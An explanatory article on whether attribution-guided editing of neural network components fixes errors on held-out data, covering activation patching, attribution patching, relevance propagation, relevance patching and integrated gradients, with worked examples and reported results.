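# Whether attribution-guided correction of neural network errors improves held-out accuracy

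## Locating an error, correcting it and testing the correction

In attribution-guided correction, researchers collect answers that a trained neural network got wrong, score its internal parts by how much each contributed to those answers, and then switch off, edit or retrain the parts with the highest scores. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), for example, compares a corrupted input with its clean counterpart, uses attribution to find the layer most responsible for the unreliable prediction, and rewrites one association in that layer. Retraining a whole network is expensive and can break behavior that was correct, so repairing only the faulty part is appealing. Whether a network's errors come from one part at a time is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on which inputs researchers use to test the corrected network.

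### From input to answer

A neural network is made of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons side by side, and one layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same while the activations vary with the input.

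Language models and many recent image classifiers are transformers, a design with some extra structure. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, fragments of words or patches of an image) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running state of these vectors the residual stream, because no layer replaces it: each layer adds its own output to what is already there. A survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, writes the two steps inside layer $l$ as

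$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attention}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

The attention step has several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's vector to another's. The feed-forward step processes each token separately and contains most of the neurons that researchers try to repair.

After the last layer, a language model multiplies the final vector by a matrix that has one column for each token in its vocabulary. Every token thereby gets a score, its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability of coming next. Since the residual stream is a sum, the logit is a sum too. If the final vector is $x = e + c_1 + \dots + c_n$, where $e$ is the original token vector and $c_k$ is what component $k$ added, then the logit of token $t$ is

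$$w_t \cdot x = w_t \cdot e + \sum_k w_t \cdot c_k,$$

with $w_t$ the column for $t$ (this leaves aside a rescaling step, layer normalisation). A component here is any internal part that one can score or change: a layer, an attention head, a neuron, a single weight. An attribution is a score for how much a component, or a feature of the input, contributed to a given output.

As an attribution, the term $w_t \cdot c_k$ covers only the component's direct effect. An early component also changes the input to every later one. To include these indirect effects, one can change the component and rerun the network, or one can use a gradient, which is how much an output would change per unit of a very small change in an activation or weight. Training uses gradients to adjust weights, and many attribution methods use them to estimate effects without the reruns.

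### What counts as an error

An image classifier makes an error when its label differs from the right one. Errors in language models are harder to locate, because a model may write hundreds of tokens before it reaches an answer and can go wrong at any of them. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the error as the earliest token at which the output leaves a correct course. It pairs this token with an alternative that puts the output back on course, and attributes the difference between the two logits. This difference must be above 1, which means the wrong token was at least 2.7 times as probable as the alternative. Most failures yielded no such pair and dropped out before attribution. The share that yielded one was 40.7% on a mathematics benchmark and between 17.0% and 20.8% on benchmarks for coding, instruction-following and agent tasks.

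The way replies are marked also affects how many errors a model appears to make. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a language model that missed emergencies in short descriptions of patients. When they marked its free-text replies by searching for keywords, the model appeared to catch 65 of 144 hazards, or 45%. With a refined version of the search, the figure for the same model was 73%. Much of the apparent error therefore came from the marking scheme, and changing the network would have been the wrong way to fix it.

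### Explaining, correcting, carrying over

Explaining an error, correcting it on the examples studied, and correcting it on new examples each need separate evidence, but researchers often conflate them.

Tan and colleagues use attributions to explain errors. In one case, a small model wrote a comma in an itinerary even though the instructions banned commas. The attributions showed that the word "commas" in the prompt had not counted against the comma, whereas in a larger model of the same family it clearly had. This finding helps explain the error but does not change the small model. For many of the mathematics errors, their method gave no explanation. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish locating, which they compare to diagnosis, from intervening, and they criticize other surveys for blurring the distinction.

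*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a correction carries over from studied examples to new ones. The researchers trained an on-off switch for each row of the feed-forward weight matrices in two language models with about 8 billion parameters, to find a small set of rows whose removal corrected wrong answers without changing right ones. They did this for each model on five sets of school arithmetic questions, each built on a single pattern of reasoning. Switching off fewer than 1% of the rows raised accuracy by an average of 87 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 75 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, measured on the full sets, including the four fifths used for training. When the researchers reworded the questions and switched off the same rows without searching again, the average gains were 15 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in Llama. Accuracy on the reworded questions improved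 in all ten combinations of model and question set, but Qwen3-8B lost most of its original gain.

### Grades of held-out data

The repair set is the wrongly answered examples that researchers use to locate a fault and build a correction. Held-out accuracy is the share of right answers on examples used neither to build the correction nor to tune it. Basu and colleagues tried one correction, a vector added to the network's activations, at five strengths. The best result they report, 19 missed hazards corrected and 4 caught ones lost, came at the highest strength. They also measured this result on the same 79 misses and 65 catches they had used to compute the vector, so it is weak evidence of how the correction would perform on new patients. Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner design in *RepTran* to repair image classifiers. For one dataset, they used 40,000 images to train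 the network, another 10,000 to find and repair its errors, and a further 10,000 only for testing.

Held-out sets differ in how similar they are to the repair set. For example, the repair set might contain the question "A shop sells 3 pens for $2. What do 12 pens cost?"

| Held-out set | What changes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Same template | Names and numbers | A farm sells 4 melons for $5. What do 20 melons cost? |
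| Reworded question | Phrasing only; the answer stays the same | You need a dozen pens and the shop charges $2 for every three. What will you pay? |
| New question, same benchmark | The reasoning required | Maya is twice as old as Tom. In 5 years their ages will add up to 40. How old is Tom? |
| Different benchmark | Subject, format or difficulty | A competition problem in algebra |
| Shifted data | Regularities that held throughout the repair set | Real customers' questions, with typing errors and irrelevant prices |

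The order is rough, since a network may fail on a clumsily reworded question but answer an entirely new one correctly. Rewording also changes scores by itself. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares accuracy on original and paraphrased questions and finds language models only weakly robust to such surface changes. *The Wording Effect* (2026) counts the answers that change in either direction, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On one of the patterns that Liu and colleagues studied, Qwen3-8B got 2% of the original questions right and 28% of the reworded ones before any correction. A fair test therefore compares the network before and after correction on the same reworded questions, as Liu and colleagues did.

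Liu and colleagues built a repair set from mixed arithmetic errors and retrained the rows they had located. On GSM8K, the benchmark from which the errors came, accuracy rose from 80% to 91% in Qwen3-8B and from 73% to 77% in Llama. These are held-out scores only if they exclude the questions used for the repair. On MATH-500, a different mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose from 75% to 78% in Qwen3-8B and fell from 48% to 47% in Llama.

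Shifted data is the hardest grade to define, because what counts as a shift depends on what the examples in the repair set had in common. The review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) defines shifts as differences between the distributions of training and test examples, and notes that success without a shift has often been a poor predictor of success with one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature inside a network that researchers had identified, using chat-formatted text, as a feature for refusing requests. It failed to generalise to ordinary web text, so a correction built on it would have been limited to chat-formatted text.

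### Fixing some answers and breaking others

Corrections also turn right answers wrong. Suppose a network answers 800 of 1,000 held-out questions correctly, and a correction fixes 30 of the 200 wrong answers but breaks 24 of the 800 right ones. Accuracy rises from 80.0% to 80.6%. Someone who reported only that the correction fixed 15% of errors would be telling the truth but would make the improvement look much larger.

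The break rate is the share of previously right answers that a correction turns wrong, here 24 in 800, or 3%. If $a$ is the accuracy before the correction, $r$ the share of wrong answers it fixes and $b$ the break rate, then the net gain is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,b.$$

The correction improves accuracy only if $b < r(1-a)/a$, where $a$ is the network's accuracy before the correction, $r$ is the share of its errors that the correction repairs, and $b$ is the share of its correct predictions that the correction breaks. This limit on the break rate gets stricter as accuracy rises. At 80% accuracy, the break rate must be below a quarter of the repair rate, and at 95% it must be below a nineteenth.

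Small net gains are also hard to distinguish from chance. The hypothetical correction changed 54 answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If each change were equally likely to fix or break an answer, the numbers of fixed and broken answers would differ by six or more about half the time.

The most successful of the 18 repairs by Ishimoto and colleagues targeted a single confusion between two classes of image. It corrected 20 of the 21 test images that showed this confusion (a repair rate of 95.2%), but the classifier then got wrong about 82 (0.9%) of the roughly 9,118 images it had previously got right. Overall accuracy therefore fell unless the repair also corrected at least about 62 of the 861 other errors, which the repair rate does not count. A hospital or a carmaker might still accept 82 harmless mistakes to be rid of 20 dangerous ones, but the repair would then be justified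 by the particular errors it removed rather than by an improvement in accuracy.

Basu and colleagues report how many missed hazards each method corrected and how many caught hazards it lost. Shifting activations at one layer towards those typical of caught hazards, at standard strength, corrected 6 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 6 of the 65 it had caught. These counts do not fully measure accuracy because they omit the 216 harmless cases that the model had correctly let pass. Making the model more likely to raise the alarm can turn some of those into false alarms.

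### Two comparisons

Even if a correction raises held-out accuracy, an easier method might have done as well, and the attribution might not have contributed to the gain.

The first doubt can be addressed with a black-box baseline, a rival method that doesn't inspect components, such as a better prompt or ordinary fine-tuning on the same wrong answers. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues object that interpretability researchers tend to compare their methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve", and ask for prompting and fine-tuning as standard baselines. The baseline also has to work reasonably well. Liu and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small matrices added to the network. On GSM8K, their own method beat LoRA by 3 points in Qwen3-8B and by 27 in Llama. The larger margin is less impressive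 because LoRA had lowered Llama's accuracy from 73% to 50%, so the unmodified model would also have beaten it by 23 points.

A random control, which applies the same correction to an equal number of randomly chosen components, addresses the other doubt. Results vary widely. When Liu and colleagues ran the same optimisation starting from ten random sets of rows, mean accuracy on the target questions stayed at or below 13.5%, against 90% or more for the located rows. This is strong evidence that the choice of rows matters for switching them off, but the control did not test whether retraining random rows would have done worse on GSM8K. Basu and colleagues got the opposite result in a model built around named medical concepts. Suppressing the concepts linked to hazards corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of the 47 hazards the model had caught. Suppressing random concepts corrected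 26 and lost 29. Suppression changed some answers, but the choice of concepts made no clear difference.

A correction that passes one comparison may still fail the other. Editing the located components may work far better than editing random ones but less well than a one-line change to the prompt.

### The case in five premises

The argument for attribution-guided correction then runs as follows.

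1. Attribution scores match real causal effects, so that changing a high-scoring component changes the output roughly as the score predicts.
2. They do so for wrong answers too. This needs its own evidence, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, most work on locating components has studied tasks that networks perform successfully.
3. The components behind an error are good ones to change. A neuron can contribute to one wrong answer and to a hundred right ones.
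4. The change carries over to inputs that played no part in making it.
5. The corrected network does better than one improved by black-box methods from the same examples.

The first three premises are reasons to expect success, and the last two describe it, but either group can hold without the other. Retraining almost any modest set of weights on wrong answers might improve held-out accuracy, so the last two premises could hold even if the attribution contributed nothing. The random control tests for this. Conversely, an accurate account of an error may not help to repair it. The causal premises are also hard to establish because, according to Lee and colleagues, several different features can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to say which of them is the cause. Features that score highly may also be associated with an error without affecting it. Basu and colleagues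 found 3,695 internal features that were statistically associated with hazards, but forcing the top 20 to the levels typical of caught hazards did not change a single verdict.

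## How attribution methods score the parts of a network

Activation patching measures a component's effect by changing its activation and rerunning the network, one component at a time. Large networks have too many components to test this way, so the other common methods estimate the effect instead.

### Activation patching

Activation patching takes an activation from the network's run on a reference input and inserts it into the run on an original input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the sentences "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome", and "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it should complete with "Paris". If the Colosseum sentence is the original input, the Eiffel Tower sentence supplies the new activation.

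1. Run the network on the reference input and store its activations.
2. Run it on the original input and record a metric, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".
3. Run it on the original input again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one. Everything downstream of that component is then free to change.
4. Subtract the metric in step 2 from the metric in step 3.
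5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component.

Let $L(x)$ be the metric on the original input $x$, and $n(x')$ the activation of component $n$ on the reference input $x'$. The effect of patching $n$ is

$$I(n) = L\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - L(x).$$

Researchers often divide the change caused by patching by the gap between the logit differences on the two unpatched inputs. Suppose the logit difference is −4 on the Colosseum input and 4 on the Eiffel Tower input, and patching one attention head raises the Colosseum value to 2. This closes 6 of the 8 points, or 75% of the gap. The percentages for different components need not add up to 100, because components interact.

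A component's score depends on which input is the original. Suppose that either of two heads can supply the information that the answer is Paris. Patching either one into the Colosseum run is enough to produce "Paris", so both score highly. Overwriting only one of them in the Eiffel Tower run changes little, because the other still supplies the information, so both score near zero. If the network needs the two heads together, both score near zero in the Colosseum run and highly in the Eiffel Tower run. For correcting errors, the natural choice is to make the wrongly answered input the original and a rightly answered one the reference. A high score then means that inserting the component's activation from that particular reference input would improve the wrong answer. Switching the component off or retraining it may have a different effect.

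Most of the computing time goes to step 3, which takes one forward pass (a run from input to output) per component. This is practical for coarse components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, which have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and feed-forward blocks. But each model also has at least 229,376 feed-forward neurons, and a researcher who wants to know where in the text a neuron matters has to patch it separately at each token. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. At 100 forward passes a second, patching them all would take about ten months for a single pair of prompts.

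### The right token against the produced token

For an error, the metric should compare the right token with the one that the network produced. Suppose a model answers the question about the price of 12 pens, at 3 for $2, with 6 instead of 8. A component that adds 3 to the logit of every digit contributes a good deal to the "6", but without it the model would still prefer 6 to 8. The contrastive metric

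$$L = \text{logit}(8) - \text{logit}(6)$$

cancels it out. A component that adds 2 to the logit of "6" and 0.5 to that of "8" contributes −1.5, which marks it as one that favours the mistake.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, show what goes wrong without the contrast. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". A standard attribution of that word usually picks out "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". When they asked why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", the attribution picked out "dog". For "barking" over "walking", it picked out "stop". They also tested sentences in which a grammatical rule determines which earlier word matters. Contrastive scores generally matched the rule better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones.

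The contrast does not depend on the attribution method. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applies it to a method that splits a logit into a sum of contributions. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain why a model chose a singular verb over a plural one.

Probability is a riskier metric than the logit difference because it cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research found two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the right name. In the original run of this experiment, the probability of that name was only 0.03 on average, so patching a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Measuring probability revealed only one of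 the two heads, while measuring the logit difference revealed both. This matters for errors because a network that has just answered wrongly may well assign the right answer a probability near zero.

A contrastive metric requires a correct token at the exact point where the output went wrong, and most of the failures that Tan and colleagues studied yielded no usable pair. It also ignores every token outside the pair, so a change that raises "8" above "6" might raise "7" even higher.

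### The reference input

The reference determines which differences the scores can detect. Some researchers create the reference by adding random noise to the numbers that represent a key word, while others swap the word for a similar one. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping because noise can disrupt the mechanism under study. GPT-2 small has three attention heads, called "name movers", that copy a name into the answer. On ordinary sentences, they gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. In a sentence about John and Mary, swapping the second "John" for "Mary" changes the correct answer but keeps the sentence normal, and the heads still worked as before, with the names exchanged. When the researchers added noise to that word, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the activations of the heads that steer the name movers recovered the full logit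 difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

Scores also depend on which words are altered. When Zhang and Nanda altered only the second mention of the giver's name, patching missed most of the three name movers, but nearly every variant of the method found all three when they altered the first mentions of both names. A component may therefore score low only because the two inputs do not differ in the information it processes.

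Good references are harder to find for real errors than for sentences built in pairs. If a known corruption of an image caused the error, as in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification*, the clean image is an obvious reference. The pens question has no such counterpart. The model may correctly answer the same question about 15 pens, but activations from that run would push the answer towards 10, when the right answer is 8. A rewording that the model answers with 8 would avoid this problem, but it would probably have a different number of tokens, so the positions in the two runs would not match. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which introduces relevance patching, leaves cases without a known counterpart to future work. Patching in zeros or average activations requires no second input, but the network may never produce such values in normal use.

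### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces the repeated runs with a straight-line estimate. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original input, $a'$ its activation on the reference input, and $\delta = a' - a$ the change. With everything else about the original input fixed, the metric is a function of $a$, and its Taylor expansion around the original activation is

$$L(a+\delta) = L(a) + \nabla L(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \dots,$$

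where $\nabla L(a)$ is the gradient and $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Moving $L(a)$ to the left and dropping everything after the gradient term gives the estimate

$$\hat I(n) = (a' - a)\cdot\nabla L(a).$$

For example, if the activation changes from (1, 2) to (3, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −2), the score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−2) = 3.

One forward pass on each input supplies $a$ and $a'$ for every component. A single backward pass supplies all the gradients, because the network computes them in a chain. If $a$ affects the metric only through a later activation $b$, then

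$$\frac{dL}{da} = \frac{dL}{db}\cdot\frac{db}{da},$$

so the gradient for $a$ requires the gradient for $b$ first. The backward pass starts at the metric and works towards the input, and on its way it obtains the gradient for every activation in between. As Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out, these are intermediate results of an ordinary backward pass, so nothing more is needed than to keep them. Each score then costs only a subtraction and a multiplication (or a few thousand, for a long vector).

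This shortcut rules out some metrics. Activation patching can use the KL divergence, which measures how far a patch moves the model's whole distribution of next-token probabilities. Before any patch, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and every component would score zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific metrics, such as the logit difference.

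Researchers usually average scores over many pairs of inputs. Kramár and colleagues drop the signs before averaging, so that positive and negative effects cannot cancel, whereas Rezaei Jafari and colleagues keep the signs in their definition. A component that raises the right answer by 2 logits on half of the questions and lowers it by 2 on the rest scores 2 by the first method and 0 by the second. The 2 is better for finding out which components matter, but the 0 is useful to a researcher about to switch components off, because it shows that the gains and losses from doing so would cancel on average.

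The estimate fails when the metric is nonlinear between $a$ and $a'$. This is common with attention weights. When a head already gives nearly all of its attention to one token, small changes to its inputs hardly affect the weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if the reference activation would completely redirect the head's attention. To avoid this, Kramár and colleagues recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

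They also describe a failure caused by cancellation. Suppose a component raises the metric by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimate is 5 − 5 = 0, and an influential component drops out of the ranking. They address this by repeating the backward pass with one layer blocked at a time, which disturbs the cancellation, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting scores. They then check the top-ranked components with actual activation patching. This check removes components that scored too high, but it cannot recover influential ones that scored too low to be checked.

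Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead add back the first term that attribution patching leaves out, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$. The matrix $H$ would be enormous, but the term needs only the product $H\delta$, which they compute by differentiating $\nabla L\cdot\delta$ in one additional backward pass. When the ratio of the term's absolute value to that of the original estimate is close to 1, the error may be as large as the estimate.

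### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) came from work on image classifiers and was designed to divide an output among the parts of the network that produced it. It treats the output, for instance a logit of 4, as a quantity called relevance. Each neuron passes its relevance back to its inputs, layer by layer. Relevance should be conserved, so the relevance in every layer should add up to the same total, here 4.

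Take neuron $j$ in a linear layer, with inputs $z_i$, weights $w_{ij}$ and an added constant $b_j$, the bias. The usual rule distributes relevance $R$ in proportion to what each input added:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j.$$

If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a neuron whose total and relevance are both 4, they receive relevances of 6 and −2. With a bias of 1 and a relevance of 5, the total would be 5, and the inputs would still receive 6 and −2 while the bias absorbed the remaining 1. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that conservation is therefore only approximate in real networks. The small number $\varepsilon$ makes the scores less extreme when the total is near zero. Contributions of 5 and −4.9 sum to 0.1, so without $\varepsilon$ a relevance of 1 would become 50 and −49. With $\varepsilon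 = 0.1$, the inputs receive 25 and −24.5, which sum to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost.

With $\varepsilon = 0$, LRP's rule for linear layers gives exactly the same scores as Gradient×Input, which multiplies each activation by its gradient. The two methods differ only at the non-linear steps, where Gradient×Input can create or lose relevance.

Gradient×Input double-counts relevance when an attention head multiplies values by attention weights. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, their product is 2. Gradient×Input assigns 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the weight and 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the value, so a relevance of 2 becomes 4. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by treating the attention weights as constants, which gives all the relevance to the value. A later variant, AttnLRP, gives half to each and then continues back through the calculation that produced the weights.

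This choice can matter a great deal for errors. If the model got the pens question wrong because a head attended to "3" instead of "12", the error came from whatever set the attention weights. Under the rule of Ali and colleagues, no relevance passes through those weights, so the components that set them receive none for setting them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) points out that if the weights receive no relevance, AttnLRP's rule for the softmax, the function that turns a head's raw scores into percentages, is never used. AttnLRP is not always the better choice, though, since Arras and colleagues found that the best method differed between model families.

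Normalisation loses relevance. This step subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so that doubling every number leaves the result practically unchanged. Gradient×Input in effect measures how the output responds when all inputs grow in proportion, and here the response is almost nil. Ali and colleagues show that the fraction of relevance that survives is

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]},$$

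where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 gets through. They solve the problem by treating the standard deviation as a constant, so that only linear operations remain.

Activation functions have the simplest rule. Each one turns a single number $z$ into another, $g(z)$, so all the relevance of the output passes to the input. In gradient terms, this replaces the slope $g'(z)$ with the ratio $g(z)/z$.

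### Relevance patching

The rules of LRP can thus be written as changes to the backward pass. Programmers mark part of a calculation as a constant, which leaves its value unaffected but makes the backward pass ignore how that part depends on the input. For an activation function, they write $g(z)$ as

$$z\cdot\left[\frac{g(z)}{z}\right]_{\text{constant}}.$$

The value is still $g(z)$, so the network's output doesn't change, but the slope is now $g(z)/z$. Arras and colleagues prove that substitutions like this reproduce the main LRP rules for transformers.

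Relevance patching (RelP) uses this altered backward pass for attribution patching. LRP gives a component with activation $a$ the relevance $a\cdot\rho$, where $\rho$ is a coefficient that plays the part of the gradient. RelP puts $\rho$ in the gradient's place:

$$\hat I_{\text{RelP}}(n) = (a' - a)\cdot\rho.$$

As before, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues average this over pairs of inputs, and the cost is still two forward passes and one backward pass. They list these replacement rules:

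| Step in the network | Ordinary backward pass | Rule for RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Uses the weights | The same, with optional variants that reduce noise or favour positive contributions |
| Activation function | Slope $g'(z)$ | Ratio $g(z)/z$ |
| Normalisation | Follows changes in the standard deviation | Constant standard deviation |
| Attention | Follows changes in the attention weights | Constant attention weights |
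| Gate (one activation multiplied by another) | Full slope for both factors | Half the slope for both factors |

The RelP paper tested a version of the method that leaves out the attention rule and uses the basic rule for linear layers. This version therefore differs from attribution patching only at normalisation, activation functions and, in the two model families that have them, gates. It mostly agreed better with activation patching than attribution patching did.

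RelP no longer follows from a Taylor expansion, because the gradient is the best linear estimate for very small changes and $\rho$ generally differs from it. Conservation does not guarantee accuracy either, because it concerns how a total divides among the parts, whereas patching measures the effect of giving one part a particular new value. RelP's accuracy therefore has to be shown by experiment.

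### A worked example

We can compare the two estimates using a single activation $a$. Let the metric be $f(a) = \max(0, a-1)$, which is zero up to $a = 1$ and then rises with a slope of 1. At the original activation of 3, the metric is 2. Attribution patching uses the slope at 3, which is 1, while the ratio rule uses $f(3)/3 = 2/3$.

| Activation patched in | True effect | Gradient estimate | Ratio estimate |
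|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −2.5 | −1.67 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −1.33 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.67 |

Patching in 0 takes the metric from 2 to 0. The gradient estimate of this change is too large because it extends the slope past the point where the metric reaches zero. The ratio estimate follows a straight line from the original point to the origin, so it is exact at 0 for any function with $f(0) = 0$. Patching in 2 stays on the sloping part of the function, where the gradient estimate is exact and the ratio estimate is a third too small. In this example, the ratio estimate is more accurate when the patched-in value is below 0.6, and the gradient estimate is more accurate above that. More generally, the gradient estimate tends to be more accurate when the reference input is close to the original.

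The correction by Zhang and Wang, whose analysis assumes smooth functions, does not help here. The function has a sharp corner at 1 but no curvature at 3, so the second-order term is zero and the estimate for patching in 0 remains −3.

Both estimates also fail if the original activation lies on the flat part. At 0.5, the slope and the ratio are both zero, so both methods predict that patching in 3 will have no effect, when it would raise the metric by 2. Some errors could involve this case, where a neuron that should have activated did not. The neuron's own output can still get a good score, because changing that output may affect the metric, but earlier components get a score of zero for any path through the inactive neuron.

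The example treats $f$ as a single activation function. If the −1 were a bias in front of the common function $\max(0, z)$, then $z$ would be 2, and the slope and the ratio would both be 1. The methods give different results on smoother functions such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses. At $z = 1$, GELU has a value of 0.84 and a slope of 1.08. Patching in 0 changes the value by −0.84. The ratio gives exactly this change, while the gradient overestimates its size. Patching in 0.9 changes the value by −0.107, compared with −0.108 from the gradient and −0.084 from the ratio.

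### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid the choice between the slope at one end and a fixed ratio by averaging the slope along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined the method for input features, such as pixels, and a neutral baseline, such as a black image. Applied to a single activation, the formula is

$$\hat I_{\text{IG}}(n) = (a'-a)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla L\big(a+\alpha(a'-a)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

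From 3 to 0, the slope of $f$ is 1 for two thirds of the way and 0 for the rest. The average slope is 2/3, so the estimate is −3 × 2/3 = −2, which is correct. The estimate for patching in 2 is −1, which is also correct. Both other methods were wrong about the change from 0.5 to 3. There the slope is 1 for four fifths of the way, so this method gives the correct estimate of 2.5 × 0.8 = 2. In practice, researchers average the slope over a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points, the estimate for patching in 0 is −2.1 instead of −2.

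This accuracy depends on moving one component alone, which would again require separate runs for each. Li and Subramani use a version that moves the whole input gradually from the reference to the original and scores all components along the way. This version guarantees only that the scores of all the input features add up to the total change in output, a property called completeness. Suppose the output is the product of two features and both go from 0 to 1. Each feature gets a score of 0.5, and the scores correctly add up to 1. But changing just one feature from 0 to 1 would have left the output at 0, and then returning just one from 1 to 0 after both had changed would have lowered the output by the full 1.

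Each point on the path also adds computation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used ten points, and Zhang and Wang put the running time of integrated gradients at about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for models with 8 billion parameters or more. RelP needs much less computation, but it selects largely different components. When Li and Subramani used both methods on the same tasks, on average only 23% of the components selected by either method were selected by both.

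## How far the scores can be trusted, above all on wrong answers

If RelP and integrated gradients select such different components, they cannot both agree closely with activation patching. Most direct comparisons of the fast methods with activation patching use sentences that models complete correctly, and the evidence on wrong answers is newer and less encouraging.

### Agreement with activation patching

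Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested attribution patching and RelP on sentences like the one about John and Mary, where the model has to work out who receives the book. They used 100 pairs of these sentences, swapping the two names within each pair, and scored the residual stream, attention layers and feed-forward layers of eight language models. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each method's scores and those from activation patching. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

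| Model | Residual stream: attribution patching | Residual stream: RelP | Attention: attribution patching | Attention: RelP | Feed-forward: attribution patching | Feed-forward: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
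| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

RelP's scores agreed with the true effects better than attribution patching's did in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention in GPT-2 small, where both methods did well. RelP's advantage was usually largest in the feed-forward layers, and in GPT-2 large, attribution patching's scores for those layers were almost unrelated to the true effects. RelP's own agreement was weakest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, where its scores account for only 30% to 39% of the variance in the true effects. Because the comparisons include only one model of that size, it is unclear whether size or model family explains the weaker agreement.

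Even a high correlation is not enough to establish the first premise. Scores that were all half the true effect would still correlate perfectly, so a correlation supports a ranking of components but not a prediction of how far a logit will move. These scores also describe the output of a whole layer at one token, while many corrections change single neurons. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) compared attribution patching with the actual removal of individual neurons. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, was 0.65. This was too low to pass Mishra's own check, so Mishra drew conclusions only about groups of neurons.

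### The response of later layers

Attribution patching is inaccurate where the metric responds nonlinearly to a patch. The nonlinearity could come from the patched component itself, such as a neuron's activation function, or from the layers that take its output as input. In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times the activation function's, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the scores using only the activation function's curvature gave an error above 750%, which was worse than the error of the uncorrected scores. Most of attribution patching's error therefore comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch.

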